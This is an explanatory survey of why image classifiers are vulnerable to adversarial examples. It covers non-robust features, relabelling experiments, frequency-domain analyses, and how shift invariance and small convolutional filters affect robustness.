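The off-manifold view is most convincing for very small changes spread over many pixels. But random weights left over from initialization cannot explain why every such change fools the classifier, because some of the fine detail that attackers alter helps predict the label in real photographs.

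## The view that classifiers rely on image detail people cannot see

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict labels, whether or not people can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that predict the label of new pictures but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. On this view, an attacker replaces faint evidence for the right category with faint evidence for a wrong one.

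### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change within the attacker's budget:

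$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

For example, suppose every 32×32 cat picture contains a faint checkerboard that raises half of its 3,072 values by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01, and every dog picture contains the reverse pattern. A network can detect the pattern by multiplying each value by +1 or −1 to match the checkerboard, then taking the average. If the rest of the picture adds independent random values with a typical size of 0.1, averaging all 3,072 shrinks their contribution to about 0.1/√3,072, or 0.0018. The checkerboard's 0.01 is more than five times as large, so the network is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the average by 0.031, turning a cat's +0.01 into −0.021, which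 the network would classify as a dog.

This view also explains why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same faint patterns.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether attacks alter useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

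1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong category for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every label to the next category in the list. Under the fixed rule, birds become "cat" and deer become "dog".
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to change the picture until the network assigns it to the chosen category. The L2 budget is 0.5, or about two 8-bit steps per value if spread evenly.
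4. Give the altered picture the label of the chosen category.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, with an L2 budget of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Grouped ImageNet test accuracy |
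|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels moved by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A person who learned from the relabelled pictures would see birds labelled "cat" and call new birds cats. The new network often called new birds birds, so the small changes must have contained information about how real members of each category look.

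The random-label accuracy may come partly from robust features. An attack towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust features of cats, and with random labels nothing else in the training set counteracts this. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a linear model that used only ten robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-rule set. Under the fixed rule, robust features are strongly associated with the wrong label, so the 43.7% accuracy is better evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher random-label accuracy.

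Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) also replicated the result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

### Removing the fragile patterns from the training set

If fragile patterns cause the weakness, a training set without them should produce a robust network even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues approximated such a set using an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and changed its pixels until that network's last internal layer produced nearly the same output as it did for the original. They gave the result the original's label. Other patterns in the starting picture should be useless for prediction, because that picture has no connection to the label.

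| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered pictures | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on a control set made with a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images gave the network some robustness, but much less than adversarial training did. The gain almost disappears against larger attacks. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on the robust set had 42.2% accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

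Crawford and colleagues suggest as an explanation that robust patterns are partly made up of fragile ones, which ordinary training can learn again. They infer this from another set, which they built in the same way using the network trained on the robust set. The new pictures looked much like those made with a non-robust network.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Useful patterns do not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made attacks that fool one network f while leaving the answers of ten others, trained from different random starts, unchanged. For a picture x with the correct label y and a target label t, the attack lowers

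$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the other ten networks close to the right answer, which discourages changes to patterns that all the networks use. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. In the last column below, an answer is correct if it matches the moved label, such as "cat" for a bird.

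| Attack used to alter the pictures | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling | Accuracy on moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target about 99% of the time, but a new network trained on the resulting images learned almost nothing about the true categories. Instead, it learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Crawford and colleagues also confirmed this, with accuracies of 7.8% for the fixed rule and 11.3% for random labels.

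Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, pixel values run from −1 to +1, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each value. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer between very similar pictures. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

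In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree that such faults exist, and say they never claimed that useful patterns cause all adversarial examples. They argue that fixing the faults would still leave the useful patterns for an attacker to exploit. They add that networks trained on their own fixed-rule set followed the hidden patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran's L2 result for ordinary PGD agrees with this, but in the L-infinity test the visible content had the stronger effect.

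To estimate how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured the effect on four others of the same design. They divided the average change in the other networks' outputs by the typical difference between real pictures of the two categories. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the altered picture much as they would to a real picture of a different category, while a score near 0 suggests a fault specific to the attacked network.

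| CIFAR-10 network | L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

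At the usual budget of 8/255, then, almost every successful PGD attack on an ordinary network altered patterns that the other networks also used. At 1/255, most successful attacks exploited faults specific to one network. The score measures shared patterns only indirectly, since networks of the same design might also share faults. But Nakkiran's results support the connection, because attacks that did not transfer were also useless for training a new network.

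Crawford and colleagues also removed many of the faults by training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. At 1/255, the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, however, accuracy under attack was still only 0.6%. The average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at about 0.013 per value, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. These results fit the prediction that fixing faults leaves most of the vulnerability in place.

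### Whether the patterns are useful for anything else

A pattern can predict labels without containing much information about what is in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this by training networks, without labels, on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures.

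On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 categories, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 for a network trained with labels and 0.141 for a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. The ratios for robust features were 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, gave ratios of 0.433 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training.

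That weakens the claim that these patterns are as informative as visible ones, but it does not explain away the relabelling experiment, because a classifier trained on labels needs only a pattern that predicts them. Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust features from a network trained on labels, so a network trained in another way might rely on different non-robust features.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that medical images contain many useful non-robust features, which look like noise when isolated. *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. This can happen because a pattern that predicts the label on average may still suggest the wrong label for a particular picture. The paper identifies a set of ordinary test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard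 ones.

### Describing an image by its frequencies

Many researchers have tried to identify which spatial frequencies contain the fragile patterns. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in intensity, such as the broad shape of an object, and high frequencies to changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine texture and sharp edges.

The cosine transform measures how strongly each frequency is present. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the formula for a row of N pixels:

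$$g[k]=\lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{\tfrac1N},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{\tfrac2N}\ \text{ for } k>0$$

Here g[0] is proportional to the average brightness, and larger values of k correspond to faster variation. The two rows below have the same average, but one gets steadily brighter and the other alternates.

| Row of four pixels | g[0] | g[1] | g[2] | g[3] |
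|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 1.00 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.18 |

The steady row has almost all its variation in g[1], while the alternating row has most of it in g[3]. The Fourier transform is similar but uses waves that wrap around the edges of the image, and under it all the variation in the alternating row is at the highest frequency. For a whole picture, each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency.

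Both transforms are reversible and, when scaled this way, preserve L2 length. A low-pass filter sets the strengths of the high frequencies to zero and converts the result back into pixels, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies and leaves mostly edges and fine texture.

### Networks trained on filtered images

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) used the Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They arranged the frequencies on a grid with the lowest at the centre, then assigned those within a radius r to the low-frequency part and the rest to the high-frequency part.

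With r = 12, they found eight test pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly when given the original or only the high-frequency part, but incorrectly when given only the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency versions looked almost identical to the originals, and the high-frequency versions were barely recognisable. These hand-picked cases show that a network can depend on fine detail, but not how often it does.

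In a broader test, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one part of each picture and tested them on complete, unaltered pictures.

| Radius r | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All the networks reached at least 93% accuracy on their own training pictures. But for r = 8 and above, networks trained on high frequencies did little better than chance on complete pictures. The complete pictures also contained strong low frequencies that were missing from these networks' training pictures, so the low accuracy does not show that high frequencies contain no useful information.

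In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on pictures filtered in the same way. On ImageNet, a network reached over 50% accuracy with a severe high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail. People could barely see anything in these pictures until the researchers amplified what remained. With a severe low-pass filter that left only blobs of colour, accuracy was over 30%. Fine detail can therefore predict the category of new pictures, but the experiment doesn't show how much a network uses that detail when the rest of the picture is available.

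Wang and colleagues found that networks tend to learn low frequencies first. After one pass through the training data, their network classified about 40% of the pictures correctly from frequencies within r = 4. They suggest that it later learns high frequencies to improve its accuracy further.

### Heat maps and ordinary image corruptions

A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every wave on the frequency grid. Every wave had an L2 norm of 4, more than twice the norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. The map shows each error rate as a colour, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

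An ordinary network made many errors when images were altered at any but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random Gaussian noise both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but made the network more sensitive to changes at the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues added random noise only at a small group of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two, but it did much worse than they did with high-frequency noise.

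Training on noise probably has this effect because photographs vary mostly at low frequencies. Independent noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel also adds noise of about 0.1 to the strength of every wave in the image. This obscures the weak high frequencies much more than the strong low ones, so the network learns to rely on low frequencies.

This matters for ordinary changes in image quality as well as for attacks. CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five severities. Relative to the frequency content of a photograph, noise and many kinds of blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues cite earlier results in which adversarial training and training on noise helped against noise and many blurs but lowered accuracy under fog and contrast changes. Adversarial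 training, which can make a network more robust to small attacks, lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe contrast change.

Researchers tested this explanation by placing a low-pass filter in front of a network. As expected, its accuracy improved under noise and blur and fell under fog and contrast changes. They then trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as real fog. Contrary to expectation, the network became much worse at classifying foggy pictures.

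| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog-like noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

This network's heat map did improve at low frequencies. So the average strength of a corruption at each frequency is not enough to predict its effect, perhaps because fog has a structure that random noise lacks. AutoAugment, a more varied set of image transformations optimised for accuracy on clean pictures, worked better and helped with nearly all the corruptions.

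Newer models that take both pictures and text are also more sensitive to some frequencies than others. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) first measured which frequencies two InternVL3 models detect best, then added noise of different frequencies to pictures. Noise at the best-detected frequencies reduced accuracy much more than noise at other frequencies, even though the root-mean-square change to the pixels was the same.

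### Whether attacks are high-frequency noise

These experiments encouraged the idea that adversarial examples are simply high-frequency noise, in which case blurring every picture would be a good defence. Ilyas and colleagues do not describe adversarial examples this way, since their definition of a non-robust feature does not involve frequency.

Maiya and colleagues tested the idea with attacks restricted to chosen frequencies. At each step, they took the cosine transform of the input gradient, set all other frequencies to zero, and converted the result back into a change to the pixels. High-frequency attacks were more successful against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low-frequency attacks were more successful after adversarial training. In networks trained on ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet, attacks concentrated on low and middle frequencies even without adversarial training. The restriction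 was only approximate for L-infinity attacks, because taking the sign of the change reintroduces other frequencies.

Low-frequency attacks can also be invisible. Maiya and colleagues report that people could not see them in the larger pictures, and cite earlier low-frequency attacks that often succeeded against adversarially trained networks.

Maiya and colleagues also measured how much training depends on each band by randomly removing frequencies from the training pictures. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny-ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10. They attribute these differences to the dataset. Image size could also explain part of them, since a detail one pixel wide in a 32×32 picture would be seven pixels wide at 224×224, but they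 saw similar patterns when they changed the image size.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found a direct way to measure which frequencies matter to a network. If F is a Fourier transform that preserves L2 length, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{Fx}L=F\,\nabla_xL$$

The Fourier transform of the input gradient therefore shows how fast the loss changes with the strength of each wave. They added the squared rates within rings of similar frequency and found that the totals depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies.

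Recent studies agree that classifiers have no single vulnerable frequency band. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacks on convolutional networks, whose small filters may favour fine detail, work mainly through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that attacks on an ordinary ImageNet transformer changed high frequencies less than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart did.

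In vision-language models, low-frequency attacks can work about as well as high-frequency ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) compared the two on 400 samples with a budget of 8/255. Low-frequency attacks scored 79.0% and 95.5% on two measures of success, and high-frequency attacks scored 82.3% and 94.8%. A blur that removes only high frequencies would not protect these models from low-frequency attacks.

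## The view that convolution itself adds fragility

Attacks on convolutional networks tend to use finer detail than attacks on transformers, so architecture partly affects where a network is weak. There are two arguments that convolution causes part of the weakness. The first is that a network that gives the same answer wherever a pattern appears has fewer ways to tell images apart. The second is that small filters bias training towards high frequencies.

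### A white dot and a black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with two pictures, a white dot and a black dot, each on a grey background. Grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1, so distances are twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between the two pictures is 2. A linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each, whatever the size of the picture. To reach that boundary, an attacker must fade the dot to grey, which anyone would notice.

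Now suppose the linear classifier must also give the same answer for every wrap-around shift of each picture. Singla and colleagues prove that it can then use only the average brightness. Let w be the weights, with an L2 norm of 1, and let x^s be the picture x shifted by s places. Over all d shifts, each weight multiplies each pixel value exactly once, so the average score is

$$\frac1d\sum_{s=0}^{d-1} w\cdot x^s=\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

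Some shifts of a picture score no higher than its average and some score no lower. The gap between the two categories therefore cannot exceed the gap between their average scores. The sum of the weights is at most √d, which it reaches when every weight is 1/√d. With equal weights, shifting a picture doesn't change its score at all, so this choice achieves the largest possible gap:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left|\sum_i x_i-\sum_i x'_i\right|$$

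The pixel values add up to +1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. The gap is 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels, so each picture is 1/√d from the boundary. For a 32×32 greyscale picture, d is 1,024 and the distance is 1/32.

An attacker can cover that distance by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024, an eighth of an 8-bit step. Rounding to 8 bits would erase that change, but the attacker can instead darken 128 pixels by one full step each, which has an L2 norm of only 0.09 and still leaves a white dot in the picture.

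The bright-or-dark classifier described earlier also has equal weights, but extra pixels do not weaken it, because the difference in total brightness between its categories grows with the size of the picture. In the dot example, that difference is the same at every size. Relying on average brightness is therefore a weakness only when the categories have nearly the same average brightness.

Shift invariance alone does not force the distance down to 1/√d. A non-linear classifier could compare a picture with every shifted copy of both dots and choose the closest. The nearest white-dot and black-dot copies are √2 apart, so its boundary would be about 0.71 from each picture at any image size. No shift-invariant classifier can do better for both pictures. Invariance therefore lowers the best possible distance from 1 to 0.71, and the rest of the drop comes from separating the pictures by brightness.

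### Why a convolutional network may learn only brightness

Singla and colleagues next show that some non-linear networks also end up with this brightness boundary. They use the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training barely moves any single weight. Such a network classifies a new picture z by comparing it with each training picture x using a fixed function k(z, x). This function, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights.

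Suppose the only training pictures are x and its negative, −x, with opposite labels. The answer for z then depends on whether k(z, x) or k(z, −x) is larger. For a fully connected network with one hidden layer and no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's total), the non-linear parts of the two comparisons cancel:

$$k(z,x)-k(z,-x)=2\,z\cdot x$$

The boundary is flat and lies halfway between x and −x, so the distance is 1 for the dots. A convolutional network with global average pooling compares every patch of z with every patch of x and averages the results. If each patch has q pixels, the difference becomes

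$$\frac{2}{d^2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_i\cdot x_j=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

z_i and x_j are patches on the left and single pixel values on the right. Only the total brightness of z affects the sign, so the distance falls to 1/√d.

The result follows from the identity ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, which holds for any number a. Because of it, the difference between such a network's outputs for an image and its negative is a linear function of the image. After global pooling, that difference depends only on the image's total brightness. Biases or further layers can remove this restriction.

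The theorem covers a narrow case, with one hidden layer and two training pictures that are exact opposites. But Singla and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary width, which do not meet its assumptions. Fooling the fully connected network still took an average L2 change close to 1, while fooling the shift-invariant convolutional network took only about 1/√d.

### Tests on real pictures

Singla and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond dots by comparing ordinarily trained networks that differ in shift invariance. They measured invariance by consistency under shifts, and robustness with L2 and L-infinity PGD attacks. The less invariant networks were more robust in every comparison in the table. The consistency figures are comparable only within a row, because the size of the shifts varies between rows. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and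 AlexNet is an early convolutional network that uses fully connected layers instead of global pooling.

| Pictures | Less invariant networks | More invariant networks | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected, 16% to 21% | One convolutional layer with global pooling, 100% by design | Layer types and sizes; accuracy is similar |
| SVHN | Fully connected | ResNets | ResNets are deeper and much more accurate |
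| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, 34.8%; sparse fully connected, 29.2% | ResNets, over 75% | ResNets are more accurate; the sparse network uses a different training method |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 78.1% | Other convolutional networks, over 85% | AlexNet has an older design |
| ImageNet | Two vision transformers, 78.1% and 83.5% | Two ResNets, 87.2% and 88.3% | Self-attention and network size |

The accuracy differences in the last column weaken most of these comparisons. A more accurate network may have learned more of the faint patterns that help it classify ordinary pictures but that an attacker can reverse. Accuracy could therefore account for some of the difference in robustness on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Other researchers had blamed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, but Singla and colleagues ruled this out on ImageNet by showing that AlexNet was also more robust than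 VGG networks trained without it.

A further experiment on MNIST changed little except the degree of shift invariance. Every network had one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters of 28×28 pixels, the size of the whole image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Wrap-around padding adds more positions, and with enough padding the filters cover every shift.

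| Padding | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

The more invariant networks were less robust. Small filters cannot explain the result, because the filters were as large as the picture. This is the strongest evidence from real pictures that invariance reduces robustness, although the pictures were handwritten digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

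Singla and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kamath and others, who found that making networks more invariant to rotation reduced their adversarial robustness. They suggest removing invariances that a task does not need. This advice conflicts with the efforts to restore shift invariance through blurring and adaptive sampling, unless the benefit under ordinary shifts outweighs the harm under attack.

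### A case where shift invariance helps

Artificial data gave the opposite result in one case. Singla and colleagues made two tasks from signals with 2,000 values each, with n independent signals in each category. The first task used random signals that were perpendicular to each other. Shifted copies of even one such signal vary in all 2,000 dimensions. The second task used sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one category and even frequencies in the other. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no dimensions.

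The table gives the average L2 size of a successful attack.

| Signals and network | 50 signals per category | 100 signals per category | 200 signals per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The convolutional network was about a third as robust as the fully connected one on the random signals, but two to three times as robust on the waves. Whether shift invariance reduces robustness therefore depends on how shifting changes the data.

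A third task separated the effect of the number of dimensions from that of the gap between the categories. Singla and colleagues gave all the signals in a category a shared component of size p, which pushes the two categories apart, and trained only fully connected networks on them. As the number of signals rose from 50 to 200, the average attack size fell from 0.106 to 0.060 with p = 0, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with p = 0.3. The gap between categories thus predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did. They tentatively conclude that invariance harms robustness when the shifted copies of one category come close to those of another.

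### Small filters and high frequencies

The second argument is about what a convolutional network learns first and most easily. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that many different sets of weights can fit the same training pictures. The set that gradient descent reaches depends partly on the architecture, an effect called implicit bias.

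Linear networks, which have no ReLUs, are useful for studying implicit bias. However many layers such a network has, its output is equivalent to multiplying the picture by a single weight vector, β. Ortega Caro and colleagues build on a 2018 theorem by Gunasekar and others about the β that training favours:

$$\text{fully connected: smallest }\|\beta\|_2\qquad\quad \text{full-width convolution: smallest }\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}$$

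Here β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, L is the number of layers, and a full-width filter is as large as the image. With two layers, the quantity on the right is the sum of the strengths of the waves in β. One wave of strength 1 and four waves of strength 0.5 have the same L2 norm, but the first sum is 1 and the second is 2. Training therefore favours weights made from a few frequencies, and does so more strongly as depth increases.

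That theorem does not favour high frequencies over low ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute the preference for high frequencies to small filters. Their argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. For example, a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ removes a pattern that alternates with every pixel, but a wave that repeats every four pixels keeps half its amplitude. A filter as wide as the image can respond to one frequency and block all the others.

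For a filter w, a window S of a few pixels and a band Ω of low frequencies, the principle gives

$$\frac{\|w\|_{\text{outside }S}}{\|w\|}+\frac{\|\hat w\|_{\text{outside }\Omega}}{\|w\|}\ge C$$

where C depends only on the window and the band. A filter that fits inside the window makes the first term zero, so at least C of its strength must be outside the low band. This rules out small filters that respond only to low frequencies, but it does not prove that shrinking a filter always increases its response to high ones. The extension to several layers is also weaker than Ortega Caro and colleagues claim, because a stack of small blurs passes less high-frequency detail than a single blur. The case for a high-frequency bias therefore rests mainly on experiments.

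In one of these, they added a faint signal to every CIFAR-10 picture, different for each category and confined to one band of frequencies. The signal was 1,000 times weaker in the high band than in the low one, because fine detail in photographs is also weak. They trained linear networks of several designs on these pictures. A linear classifier can in principle use the signal in any band, so differences in accuracy reflect what the networks learned in training. The table gives the accuracy of networks with three hidden layers. The locally connected network has small filters like the convolutional one, but learns separate weights for each position.

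| Linear network | No signal | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the convolutional network with small filters made much use of the medium and high bands. The locally connected network did far worse, so small filters are not enough without weight sharing. Depth also mattered, since a convolutional network with small filters and one hidden layer reached just 53.6% in the high band.

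*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, extended the work to five image datasets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, small convolutional filters led to higher-frequency weights and higher-frequency attacks than full-width or locally connected ones. The pattern differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where high frequencies contain little useful information. The bias therefore requires both an architecture that favours fine detail and images in which fine detail helps classification.

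Caro and colleagues also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on grayscale CIFAR-10 images and found that the share of high frequencies in the learned weights fell as the filters grew. Among pretrained ImageNet models, attacks on purely convolutional networks had the highest frequencies. Attacks on vision transformers had lower frequencies, especially when the patches were large, and attacks on networks that mix convolution with self-attention fell in between.

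A vision transformer still contains one operation much like a convolution, since it uses the same weights to turn every patch into a token. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch position its own weights, attacks on the CIFAR-10 transformers moved to even lower frequencies. Their comparison of these transformers with a ResNet-18 is less certain because the ResNet's accuracy is near 80% in the text, similar to the transformers' accuracy, but 92% in a table.

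They also tracked attacks on a ResNet-18 during training. Early on, successful attacks were large and mostly low-frequency. As accuracy improved, the attacks became smaller and moved to higher frequencies. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn broad shapes before fine texture.

But the bias affects what an attack looks like more than whether it succeeds. With 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, attacks succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each of the 18 networks that Ortega Caro and colleagues tested, including the fully connected networks and the transformers. Small filters can help explain why attacks on convolutional networks often look like fine texture, but not why ordinary networks are so easy to fool.

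The two arguments also predict different kinds of attack. The attack on the dots is an even change in brightness across the whole picture, so it has the lowest possible frequency. The linear networks in the small-filter experiments end with a fully connected layer instead of global pooling, so they need not be shift invariant and can use patterns other than brightness.

### Looking for the weakness layer by layer

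If convolution is at fault, it should help to find out which layers of a convolutional network lose robustness. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, provide a way to do this by splitting a network in two. The early layers form a feature extractor f, and the later layers classify its output. For two pictures x and x′ from different categories, the method looks for the smallest changes that make their features identical:

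$$\min_{\delta,\,\delta'}\ \max\big(\|\delta\|,\|\delta'\|\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x'+\delta')$$

If both changes are within the attacker's budget, no later layers can classify both altered pictures correctly. Such collisions therefore limit the robust accuracy of any classifier built on those features.

In the dot example, if f replaces each picture with its average brightness, an attacker can make the two outputs equal by changing each picture by 1/√d, the same distance as in the shift-invariance theorem. Averaging discards the dot's position and contrast, and later layers cannot recover them.

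However, the method treats any layer that never gives two different inputs the same output as perfectly robust, because later layers could in principle undo its effects. Early convolutional layers usually produce far more values than they receive, so the method attributes fragility only to the later layers that shrink the data, even if an earlier layer has made the useful information hard to use.

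Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, address this by following the layer under test with a random linear projection, which mixes its outputs into fewer values, and then looking for collisions in the result. Suppose a layer multiplies a useful value by 0.01 and a useless one by 100. Both values are recoverable, so the original method detects no problem. But if the projection adds the two outputs, two pictures that differ by 1 in the useful value will differ by only 0.01 in the sum. An attacker can cancel that difference by changing the useless value by 0.0001.

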